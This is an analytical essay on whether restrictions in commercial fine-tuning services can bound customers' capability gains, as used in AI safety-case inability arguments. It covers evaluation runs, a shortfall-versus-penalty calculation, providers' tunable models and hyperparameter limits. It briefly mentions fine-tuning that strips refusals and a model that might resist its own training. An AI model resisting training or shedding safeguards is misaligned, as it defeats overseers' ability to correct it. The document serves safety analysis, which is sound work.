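# Restrictions in commercial fine-tuning services as a limit on downstream capability gains

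## Fine-tuning services and the argument for a limit

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A law firm might use it to make a general language model sort contracts the way its own lawyers do. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, by fine-tuning or otherwise. Downstream developers have a role because the company that built the model rarely has the staff or sector knowledge to adapt it to every use. In the research that Williams et al. review, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

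Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model outputs. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and train it further however they like. Other developers keep the weights private, and customers can use these closed models only through the provider's systems. Some of these companies also sell a fine-tuning service. The customer supplies data or a rule for scoring answers, and the provider trains the model and runs the result without handing over the weights. The provider decides which models customers may train and which methods, settings and data they may use.

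Some safety arguments rely on these terms. Before release, a developer may train a model intensively in a risky domain, such as biology or hacking, to find out how capable it can become. If the model stays below the danger threshold even then, the argument goes, customers working under tighter terms will get less out of it, so the developer's result can be treated as a ceiling. This argument depends on six premises, several of which can fail.

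### The path of a job through a hosted service

The fine-tuning process is much the same at OpenAI and at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. A customer starts by writing a file of examples. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* both set a minimum of 10 examples and suggest starting with 50 well-made ones, though Microsoft's guide recommends hundreds or thousands for good results. The customer then uploads the file, chooses a base model from the provider's list and a training method, and submits the job.

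The provider then checks the file's format and screens it for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older page from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o period, describes a screen for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the filter finds such material above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the offending categories and is not charged.

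Training takes minutes or hours. In a sample record from OpenAI's guide, a very small job with ten passes over its data finished in about 15 minutes. The provider then tests the tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful replies exceeds thresholds that customers cannot change. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, from harassment to instructions for illicit acts, each with its own pass mark.

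A model that passes is deployed on the provider's servers, and its weights stay there. The customer receives an identifier, a short string of text used to call the model, and can also use the tuned model as the starting point for another job. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, customers using one common type of deployment have exclusive use of the tuned model and can delete it at any time, but cannot download it.

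Someone who holds a model's weights is not limited by a provider's training options or checks. They can use any training algorithm, change every parameter, train on any data and keep the result permanently. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, but Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that nobody can effectively take an open-weight model offline once copies are in circulation.

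Whoever holds the weights can also inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts outside testers' access into black-box (send queries, read outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals) and white-box (full access, including the freedom to fine-tune). A customer of a fine-tuning service fits none of these categories well, because they change the weights without seeing them.

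Customers may not know what kind of training they have bought. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on two standard data sets, at $17.42 and $37.95 per model. The interface offered "supervised fine-tuning" but did not specify the method used.

### Training methods and settings

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the desired outputs. The algorithm compares the model's predictions with the desired output, one word or part of a word at a time, and adjusts the weights to make that output more likely. Microsoft advises most customers to start with this method.

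Each training example for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one (OpenAI, *Direct preference optimization*). DPO suits matters of taste, such as tone, where no single answer is correct.

Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require worked answers. The model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Model optimization* states that the customer defines the grader. Microsoft recommends the method for fields with clear right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and chemistry, and for models that already show some competence in the task. The model needs this competence because there is nothing to reward if every attempt fails.

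An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Extra epochs help until the model starts to memorise its examples and gets worse on new ones. Both services therefore save a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keep the last three. Customers can usually set the number of epochs and a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that the service trains in place of the full model. The usual design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and its rank sets the number of added weights. Microsoft uses LoRA in its service and describes it as faster and cheaper, with no significant loss of performance. That description weakens the case for adapters as a safety limit, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in making it.

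### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear engineers and railway operators have written them for decades, and AI developers have begun writing them too. In the part of a safety case called the inability argument, the developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability.

*Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the idea with three reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be able to take the diamond but not do so (trustworthiness). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability, because existing safety frameworks already consist of capability thresholds and tests for them. It predicts that later cases will not be able to, because models will eventually cross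 those thresholds.

A strict inability argument cannot rely on restrictions. In *Safety Cases*, the claim must hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every safeguard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction with two sample claims. The first is that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The second is that the system is capable of causing such harm but operates under restrictions, and that nobody will modify it to use that capability or steal its weights.

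An argument that relies on the terms of a fine-tuning service combines an inability argument with a control argument. The test result is evidence about what the model can do, while the claim that customers cannot increase its capabilities further depends on the service's restrictions. A developer who makes this argument therefore also has to show that the weights are secure and the restrictions work.

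### Ability and willingness

Fine-tuning can change both what a model is able to do and which requests it answers or refuses. A model that fails a hacking exercise after hundreds of full attempts lacks the ability, but a model's refusal to help with hacking is no evidence of whether it could.

Williams and colleagues write that downstream developers may raise risk in two separate ways, by improving a model's capabilities or by weakening its safety features. The findings on refusals are mixed. Research they review found that further training can undo refusals at low cost, sometimes without the customer intending it, while largely preserving capabilities. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, however, models tuned through OpenAI's service were on average safer than the base model, though with a large variance. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had built guardrails into the service. Neither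 finding shows whether the models became more capable.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines an inability argument as the claim that a model could not perform the dangerous action even with enough motivation and nothing else in its way. Tests of this claim assume that the model is performing at its best, so testers have to keep refusals from affecting the results. Charnock and colleagues mention that testers can query a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without refusals, to see the upper bound on a dangerous capability.

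If a developer tests a model that refuses half the questions, a customer whose tuning happens to remove the refusals will get a much higher score than the developer did, even though the model has gained no new ability. The providers' own checks can instead miss a real gain. OpenAI's 13 categories cover the harmful content that a tuned model produces, and none of them measures how skilled the model has become at tasks such as finding flaws in software.

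Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model a new skill and sometimes brings out one that the model already had but didn't show in ordinary use. For a safety case, both count as capability gains, because the customer ends up with a model that can use the skill either way.

### The developer's evaluation run

The developer's evaluation run is fine-tuning by the developer, before release, to find out how capable the model can be made in a risky domain. *Safety Cases* gives the standard procedure:

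- A red team, meaning testers who play the adversary, lists ways in which someone could use the model to cause serious harm.
- The team designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model which fails them could not carry out the harmful plan.
- Team members can do the tasks themselves and record how, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those demonstrations.
- If the model still fails, that is evidence of inability.

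Supervised fine-tuning is the preferred method for this. A failed reinforcement learning run is weaker evidence, because reinforcement strengthens whatever earned a reward and does not directly make the model search intelligently for reward. Goemans and colleagues describe a full effort for cases where the concern is a sophisticated attacker. The evaluators also give the model tools and scaffolding (software that lets it work through a task in many steps) and repeat the whole cycle until further rounds add little.

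Even a careful fine-tuning run can leave a model performing below its full capability. *Safety Cases* notes that the model might be able to succeed by a method missing from the demonstrations, that the optimisation might go wrong, or that the data might be too scarce or too uniform. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Goemans and colleagues add a problem that the evaluator cannot remove by taking more care: other people may have better data, such as a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. Since better demonstrations can produce better performance, they accept that this weakens the evaluator's fine-tuning as evidence.

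### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument from restrictions to a ceiling runs like this:

1. **The developer can do everything a customer can, and more.** It has the weights, so every method and setting on the service's menu is open to it, along with many that are not on the menu.
2. **Its evaluation run used that advantage in the domain of concern.** A developer that could have trained the full model on expert demonstrations, and only tried a few prompts, has not tested the ceiling.
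3. **The restrictions cost customers capability.** Training through the service produces a weaker model than free training on the same data would.
4. **Screening keeps dangerous training data out.** The material that would teach the most in a risky domain does not get through the provider's checks.
5. **Customers cannot get the same gains elsewhere,** for instance by training an open-weight model.
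6. **The restrictions last as long as the safety claim.** Terms do change. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. That change is a tightening, and a provider could also loosen its terms.

Therefore no customer will end up with more dangerous capability than the developer measured.

The opening premise is close to true by definition for methods and settings, but much weaker for data and expertise. According to Williams and colleagues, downstream developers exist because they know things about their sectors that the model's maker does not. A specialist firm's records may be exactly what the maker's red team lacked.

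### When the ceiling holds

Part of the argument is pure logic. Write S(m, d) for a model's score on a test of the risky domain after training by method and settings m on data d. Let A be the set of all training options open to the developer, and B the set that the service allows. By premise 1, everything in B is also in A. So for any one data set d:

best S(m, d) with m from B ≤ best S(m, d) with m from A

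This needs no experiment. The best item on one shelf cannot beat the best item in the whole shop.

The inequality falls short of the ceiling in two ways. It compares best possible results, whereas an evaluation reports the run that the developer actually did. It also holds the data fixed, and customers bring their own. To repair the argument, take three numbers:

- E, the developer's measured result;
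- U, the best result that unrestricted training on customers' data could reach;
- R, the best result that customers can reach on the same data through the service.

The *restriction penalty* is U − R, the capability lost because training goes through the restricted service. The *elicitation shortfall* is U − E, the distance by which the developer's measured result falls below what was there to find. Subtracting one from the other gives

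R − E = elicitation shortfall − restriction penalty

so customers stay at or below the developer's result exactly when the restriction penalty is at least as large as the elicitation shortfall.

In a hypothetical case, a base model scores 40 on a test, and the developer's evaluation run raises the score to 55. The best unrestricted run on customers' data would raise it to 68, but nobody at the developer knows this.

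| | Service reaches 60 | Service reaches 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 68 − 55 = 13 | 68 − 55 = 13 |
| Restriction penalty | 68 − 60 = 8 | 68 − 52 = 16 |
| Ceiling of 55 | fails by 5 | holds by 3 |

When the service reaches 60, its terms have removed 8 of the 28 points that free training could have added to the base model, but customers still pass the developer's mark. Evidence that adapters or epoch limits impose some penalty is therefore not enough to show that they keep customers below that mark. The penalty has to be compared with an estimate of the shortfall.

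The penalty can never be negative, because any result a customer can get under the restrictions is also available without them. The shortfall can be negative if the developer's red team had better data than any customer and trained well on it. In that case U may lie below E, and the ceiling would hold even without the restrictions.

A shortfall can also have more than one cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best possible run on the developer's own data would have scored 59. Then 4 of the 13 missing points come from a run that wasn't thorough enough, and more effort before release would recover them. The other 9 come from the customers' better data, and the developer could not recover them by training longer on its own.

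A serious evaluation run (premise 2) keeps the shortfall small, and the performance lost to the restrictions (premise 3) is the penalty. Screening (premise 4) also reduces the shortfall, by excluding some customer data. If the provider's filter blocks the data set that leads to 68, and the best one that gets through would lead to 58 without restrictions, the shortfall drops to 3 and a modest penalty is enough to satisfy the inequality.

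The calculation does not cover premises 5 and 6. If customers can reach 68 with an open-weight model, or if the provider relaxes its terms next spring, a score of 52 through today's service is still correct, but it does not limit what customers can achieve.

U and R are each the best result across all customers, and there may be very many customers. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft figures according to which its Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Most of them probably never fine-tuned a model, and very few would have been interested in a dangerous domain. Still, the developer has only one red team and one collection of demonstrations, and the ceiling has to hold even for the customer with the best data set.

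A developer can also drop the claim that customers will never exceed its own result, and rely instead on a margin between that result and the danger line. Goemans and colleagues propose "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" to account for attackers with better data, and *Safety Cases* recommends showing a margin of safety for similar reasons. If the danger line in the invented example were 65, customers who reached 60 would exceed the ceiling of 55, but the model would still be below the danger line. The 10-point margin reduces the required penalty from 13 points to 3. The argument then depends largely on that margin and less on the terms of the service.

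## Which models can be tuned, and who may tune them

The list of tunable models may restrict customers more than any other term of a fine-tuning service. Limits on epochs or learning rates can make training less effective, but customers cannot train the newest model at all if it is not on the list. R, the best result customers can reach through the service, is then the untuned model's score. If the developer measured the model before and after its evaluation run and reported the higher score, customers cannot beat that score by training.

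Customers who cannot tune the newest model can still write better prompts and connect better tools, and a safety case has to allow for both. They can also tune an older model that is still open to tuning. It is harder to tell whether a tuned older model could match or pass the newest one in a risky domain. That depends partly on how old the tunable models are, which varies a good deal among the large providers.

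### OpenAI's wind-down

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, which customers can start without negotiating with anyone. Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access that day. On July 2, OpenAI ended access for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

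Models that customers have already tuned will outlast the service, because OpenAI will keep running each one until it retires the base model. The company was due to shut down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on October 23, 2026. As of August, it had set no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini.

The choice of models was narrow even before OpenAI announced the wind-down. In a customers' discussion, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user counted only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. If that count was right, reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI ended with o4-mini in October. The public service never included a GPT-5 model, and Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI has ruled out adding models during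 the wind-down. Customers who lose a tuned model get a recommendation for a newer untuned one, such as GPT-5.5 in place of a tuned GPT-4.

### What the other providers offer

Some of OpenAI's models can still be tuned despite OpenAI's decision, because Microsoft sells them on a different schedule. In a February post on its developer blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026. It advertised itself there as the only company that would still offer this from April. Training on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini continues until Microsoft retires the base model, and the tuned versions run for another year after that. A safety argument about a model therefore has to cover every company that hosts it.

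Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which OpenAI's public service never offered. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that this had moved from preview to "gated" general availability. General availability usually means that a product has left testing and that any customer can buy it with full support, but here customers need approval to get that support. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, access is by invitation only, while o4-mini has no such condition. The GPT-5 version dates from August 7, 2025, and OpenAI is due to remove it from its own service on December 11, 2026.

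Google has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding tunable models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on October 19, 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on November 20. Google Cloud also offers preference tuning (a method like DPO) and reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models.

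Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between October 13 and November 18, but had announced no fine-tuning for any of them in its release notes up to November 23. Google publishes advice on migrating from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, yet customers could not tune 3.8 Flash until eight days after Hydrogen went on general sale.

An earlier gap lasted longer. The forum question *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a customer who ran a business service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down on June 17, 2026, while no Gemini 3 model was open to tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to Google's larger Pro tier, but the Gemini 3 models in the autumn announcements all belong to the smaller, cheaper Flash tiers.

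Anthropic has offered little commercial fine-tuning. On November 1, 2024, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku generally available through Bedrock, its service for hosting other companies' models. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock was the only fully managed service that let customers tune a Claude model, and Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* recommended tuning the model for specialised tasks such as classification and interpreting industry data.

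Sources on whether Claude can still be tuned on Amazon Bedrock can be out of date. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as tunable in one American region. But AWS had moved the model to "Legacy" status there on March 10, and under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on a Legacy model. In May, two months after new jobs had become impossible, Sawers still named Claude on Bedrock as an alternative for customers leaving OpenAI. AWS withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from the region on September 10.

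Haiku was the only Claude model on the July list, so no Claude model seems to have been open to public tuning since March. The list also includes several of Amazon's Nova models, which Amazon offers through a separate programme, Nova Forge, as well.

| Provider | Model | Method | Who may start a job | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | August 2026 |
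| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Invited customers | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Reinforcement | Customers generally | June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised | Customers generally | November 20, 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 4 models | None announced | Nobody | November 23, 2026 |
| AWS, for Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Nobody since March 10, 2026 | November 2026 |

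### The reasons that providers give

The providers' own explanations don't support the view that the strongest models in this table are held back from tuning for safety reasons.

OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting has become cheaper and faster than tuning, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Some customers suspected a shortage of computing power, and one guessed that fine-tuning might return once OpenAI had more data centres running. This is speculation, but it would fit the facts as well as OpenAI's stated reasons do. The quoted passages do not mention safety, and active customers kept access for another eight months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

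AWS closed Claude 3 Haiku to new fine-tuning jobs under a general rule for ageing models. Under the same rule, it ended new jobs on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models on September 30. The rule can't be meant to stop people from tuning Llama, because both models are open-weight and can be tuned elsewhere. In its announcement about GPT-5, Microsoft emphasised compliance guarantees and service levels but did not explain why access was restricted.

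Safety may still have played a part, since a company may have several motives and publish only the one its customers will like best. But a company can drop a restriction it adopted for commercial reasons when those reasons change, which could undermine any safety claim that relies on the restriction.

If, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, a good prompt now achieves most of what fine-tuning once did, then closing the fine-tuning service removes less capability than it appears to. Gemini 4 models accept up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or parts of words), shared between the prompt and the response. A customer who cannot train such a model can still include a large collection of worked examples in the prompt. This isn't equivalent to training, because the examples take up space in every request and don't change the model's weights, but it can still improve the performance of a model that nobody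 outside the company can tune.

### Access by invitation and by negotiation

An invitation requirement limits who can train a model, but invited customers can gain as much from training as they could if access were open. The requirement lowers the best result any customer gets only if it excludes the customers with the best data.

Microsoft's approval requirement probably works well against anonymous customers. Applicants have to go through their Microsoft account team, which suggests that those who succeed are mostly established organisations. Such organisations are less likely to want a dangerous model, but they are also more likely to own large collections of specialist records to train on. The requirement may therefore greatly reduce the chance of misuse while hardly lowering the highest capability that an approved customer could reach. Microsoft's public documentation does not set out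 the criteria for approval, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it checks applicants.

OpenAI's closure to new customers has a similar effect through a different mechanism. The pool of customers only shrinks, and those who remain qualify because they were active in the spring and early summer of 2026, which is not evidence about their intentions.

Google controls access to a frontier model's more permissive behaviour in a risky domain more tightly than access to training on a smaller model. It sells "permissive" versions of its Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity only to customers approved through its Fairwind Program, and these customers do not train the models themselves. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, is on general sale.

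Fine-tuning is also available outside the public services, through negotiated programmes whose contracts are private. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private preview in which Microsoft's engineers work inside a customer's organisation, define the task, run reinforcement learning on the customer's own data and deliver the finished system, which can draw on models from both OpenAI and Microsoft's in-house laboratory, Microsoft AI. Early customers included the accountancy firm EY, the consultancy McKinsey and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The drug company's involvement shows that such programmes can reach firms with deep biological expertise, though its project may be as harmless as drafting reports.

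Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* advertises "MAI Licensed Weights", which are at first available only through direct engagements with the company. If the licence gives customers the weights themselves, the limits of a fine-tuning service no longer apply.

The published cut-off dates have private exceptions. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, and AWS allows for private arrangements between a customer and a model's maker. Neither company says that its exception covers new training, but the exceptions show that a public table like the one above describes default terms and that a large customer may have others. A developer writing a safety case can check its own contracts, but an outside reviewer who sees only the public documentation would have to ask which models and methods each customer with negotiated terms has received.

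### How far the tunable models trail

The dates in the models' names give a rough measure of how far tunable models lag behind the strongest public ones. GPT-4.1, the best model that OpenAI's remaining customers can tune, is dated April 14, 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, went on sale almost 19 months later, on November 9, 2026. The GPT-5 version that Microsoft's invited customers can tune is 15 months older than Claude Fable 5.2. Claude 3 Haiku was two years old when AWS stopped accepting new tuning jobs for it, and it had been the smallest model in its family.

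Google's customers can tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is only one generation behind the newest Gemini models and much more recent than what OpenAI's customers can tune. However, it belongs to a lower tier built for speed and low cost, so it is not Google's most capable model.

A safety case needs the lag in months converted into a lag in capability. A general capability index could do this for overall ability by placing the best tunable model and the best released model on one scale. But an index averages over many skills, and two models with very different averages may score similarly on a particular task. The relevant comparison for a safety case is between the models' scores in the risky domain.

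Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google's customers can now fine-tune, may be reasonably capable at cybersecurity. It is the default model in CodeMender, a tool Google sells that finds and verifies software vulnerabilities and writes fixes. Google kept it as the default each time it added support for a Gemini 4 model in October and November. Cost and speed may well explain that choice, but Google still considers the model good enough for everyday vulnerability hunting.

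Developers' evaluations of older models can also become outdated. Any evaluation run for a model released in April 2025 used the data and methods of that time. A customer who tunes the same model in late 2026 may have better examples, better graders and another year and a half of published research on training. The elicitation shortfall can therefore grow even though the model stays the same. Repeating the evaluation run for as long as the model remains tunable would address this.

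### Whether tuning can close the gap

Suppose the newest model, which anyone can rent, scores 70 untuned on a test of some risky skill, and the best tunable model scores 50. If tuning adds 15 points, the customer's model scores 65, still below the newest model. If tuning adds 25, the customer has a more capable model than the public can rent. Limiting which models can be tuned therefore restricts capability only while the gain from tuning is smaller than the gap between the two untuned models.

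Tuning often lets a weaker model match a stronger one on ordinary business tasks. Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* describes using reinforcement learning to train open-weight models to turn an insurance company's questions into database queries, and to extract and reason about information in legal documents. The tuned models were more accurate on these tasks than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all stronger general models at the time. Scale AI had full control of the training, so the result doesn't show whether a restricted service would have allowed the same gains.

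More recent claims come from Microsoft AI's customers. AT&T reports that a tuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash, a small coding model, beat GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network, at a fiftieth of the cost. Optimizely, which makes website-testing software, says tuning raised a model's score on a benchmark of its kind of code from 66.1 to 83.6, also beating GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that a model the company tuned for Excel was comparable to GPT-5.4.

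These figures come from sales material, and sellers don't advertise failed projects. One of them is from Woven by Toyota, which develops automated-driving software and found that its tuned model wrote acceptable fixes in 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework. The figure excludes cases where the frontier models succeeded, and the tuned model might have failed in some of those, so it does not establish which was better overall.

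The evidence is less favourable to tuning for open-ended tasks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes training models to write research plans, using reinforcement learning with rewards that the models helped to generate. A panel of three frontier models graded the plans against detailed rubrics. Training improved every model family tested. In one set of results, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 4.9 to 18.5. The tuned models became competitive with some frontier models but remained well behind GPT-5-Thinking.

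Gains in the experiment also carried over between fields. A model trained on medical research plans improved by 15% on machine-learning plans, relative to its starting score. The researchers concluded that the models had learned what makes a research plan good in general, such as thoroughness and detail. This complicates a safety case, because a customer might raise a model's skill in a risky field without using any data from that field.

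In most of the successes, the task was narrow, the customer had its own examples, and it was fairly easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. AT&T likewise reported that the small tuned model did better at standard analysis, while the company turned to the larger Code 2 for more complex workflows. Many dangerous projects resemble those complex workflows, since they require someone to plan, recover from mistakes and combine several kinds of knowledge. A tuned model from 2025 is unlikely to outperform the newest models on such a project as a whole, but it might do so on a single step where a program can check each answer automatically, such as recognising one class of software flaw.

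Tuning an older model adds nothing if the newest model is better at the step and its safeguards allow the customer's request. If the safeguards block the request, the customer can't use the newest model's greater ability, and a weaker tuned model that does the work may be more dangerous. Comparing the models on ability alone therefore understates what tuning the older one could add.

OpenAI's restrictions on which models can be tuned do much to limit capability gains, since by January its public service will accept no new jobs on any model. Google's restrictions do less, because customers can tune a recent model that already does useful security work, and they don't need an invitation. Any limit on what those customers gain has to come from how the service trains the model and what data it accepts.

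## Limits on epochs, learning rates and adapter size

A customer who starts a fine-tuning job chooses a few hyperparameters, which are numbers that control the training, such as the number of epochs and the learning rate. Premise 3 of the ceiling argument depends partly on whether the provider's limits on these hyperparameters reduce the capability customers can gain.

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* and AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* give a minimum and a maximum for most settings. Google publishes fewer limits. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives no maximum for epochs or the learning rate, though it explains each setting and recommends keeping all the defaults for a first job.

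| Setting | OpenAI | Google, Gemini models | Amazon, Nova models | Amazon, Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 to 50 | No published maximum | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Learning rate | Multiplier above 0, no maximum | Multiplier, no published maximum | 0.000001 to 0.0001 | Multiplier from 0.1 to 2 |
| Batch size | 1 to 256 | Provider chooses | Provider chooses | 4 to 256 |
| Adapter size | No setting | Up to 8 or 16, by model | No setting | No setting |

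The Claude 3 column is historical, since AWS no longer accepts new jobs on Claude 3 Haiku. At OpenAI and Microsoft, most settings default to "auto", so the service picks the value. Microsoft does this by applying rules of thumb to the customer's data.

### Epochs

A limit on epochs matters most to customers with little data, because small data sets need more passes than large ones, according to AWS's advice to customers. Amazon allows at most five epochs for its Nova models, so a customer with 50 expert demonstrations can train on 250 examples in total, counting repeats. OpenAI allows up to 50 epochs, which raises the total to 2,500.

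With larger data sets, most of the published epoch limits are high enough to reach the best result. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a small open-weight model for up to 16 epochs on about 110,000 programming exercises with answers, and on 395,000 mathematics problems. The best scores came after four to eight epochs. Amazon's limit of five would have stopped some of those runs before their peak, though possibly with little loss in score. Full fine-tuning on the mathematics problems produced a score of 64.1% after two epochs and a peak of 64.2% after four.

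Google suggests in *About preference tuning for Gemini models* that one or two epochs of supervised fine-tuning are usually enough, and Amazon's default for Nova is two. AWS marks the 10-epoch limit for Meta's Llama 3.1 models as adjustable, but doesn't mark the limits for Nova or Claude 3 that way.

### Learning rates and batch sizes

If the learning rate is too low, training ends before the model has learned much, and if it is too high, each step overshoots and training becomes unstable. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review of adapter designs, lists the learning rate as the setting to which adapters are most sensitive compared with full fine-tuning.

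Google's customers can apply a multiplier to the recommended learning rate for a Gemini model, but they can't set the rate directly. Google lets them set the learning rate and batch size only for open-source models, according to Google Cloud's *Class SupervisedHyperParameters (2.9.0)*, updated in November 2026.

Customers probably lose little from the missing control over the learning rate. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on adapters. The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, a ratio fitted across 14 models. The best rate for an adapter changed by less than a factor of two between a rank of 4 and a rank of 512. A provider that has found a good default for a model has therefore already done most of the tuning that a customer would need. Very short runs did better at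 about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate, which a customer could reach by applying a multiplier of 1.5 to a tenfold default. Even the narrow range of multipliers that AWS allowed for Claude 3 included 1.5.

Amazon's limit for Nova is harder to judge because it is an absolute learning rate, 0.0001. Biderman and colleagues recommended trying adapter rates of up to 0.0005 on the 7-billion-weight model they used. But the best rate differs between models, and AWS's list of settings doesn't mention whether Nova customers train an adapter or the full model. Outsiders can't tell from that list whether the limit reduces the gains from fine-tuning.

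The batch size is the number of examples the service processes before each update to the weights. Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt adapters more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank doesn't help. But both methods worked best with small batches, so Google's control over batch size would weaken a customer's model only if Google chose large batches, perhaps to finish jobs faster.

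### Limits on data and spending

The limits on training data are generous. As of December 2025, Google Cloud accepted files of up to 1 GB for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, containing up to 10 million text examples or 300,000 examples with images or other media. Customers whose text examples average more than 100 bytes, about the length of a short sentence, reach the file size limit first.

At roughly four bytes per token, 1 GB of English text is about 250 million tokens, or some 2,000 full-length books. AWS allowed fewer examples for Claude 3 Haiku, but not less text. Its limit was 10,000 training records of up to 32,000 tokens each, or up to 320 million tokens in total.

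Under quotas that Microsoft published in March 2025, the number of tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of epochs could not exceed 2 billion, and a job failed if it ran for more than 720 hours. Every run that Biderman and colleagues did on worked exercises would have fitted within the token limit, including 16 epochs on the programming set, which came to about 1.16 billion tokens. Their longest runs on raw text used 20 billion tokens and would have exceeded it.

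Microsoft also automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job, and a resumed job has no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from an unexpected bill but does not restrict those willing to pay more.

### Continuous tuning

A limit on one job would restrict the total amount of training only if customers could not train the resulting model further in another job. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes a standard feature that lets customers further train a model they have already tuned, or a checkpoint of it, with more epochs or examples. Google recommends this for a model that hasn't yet learned enough from its data, and for keeping a model up to date. The feature became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same day as supervised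 fine-tuning.

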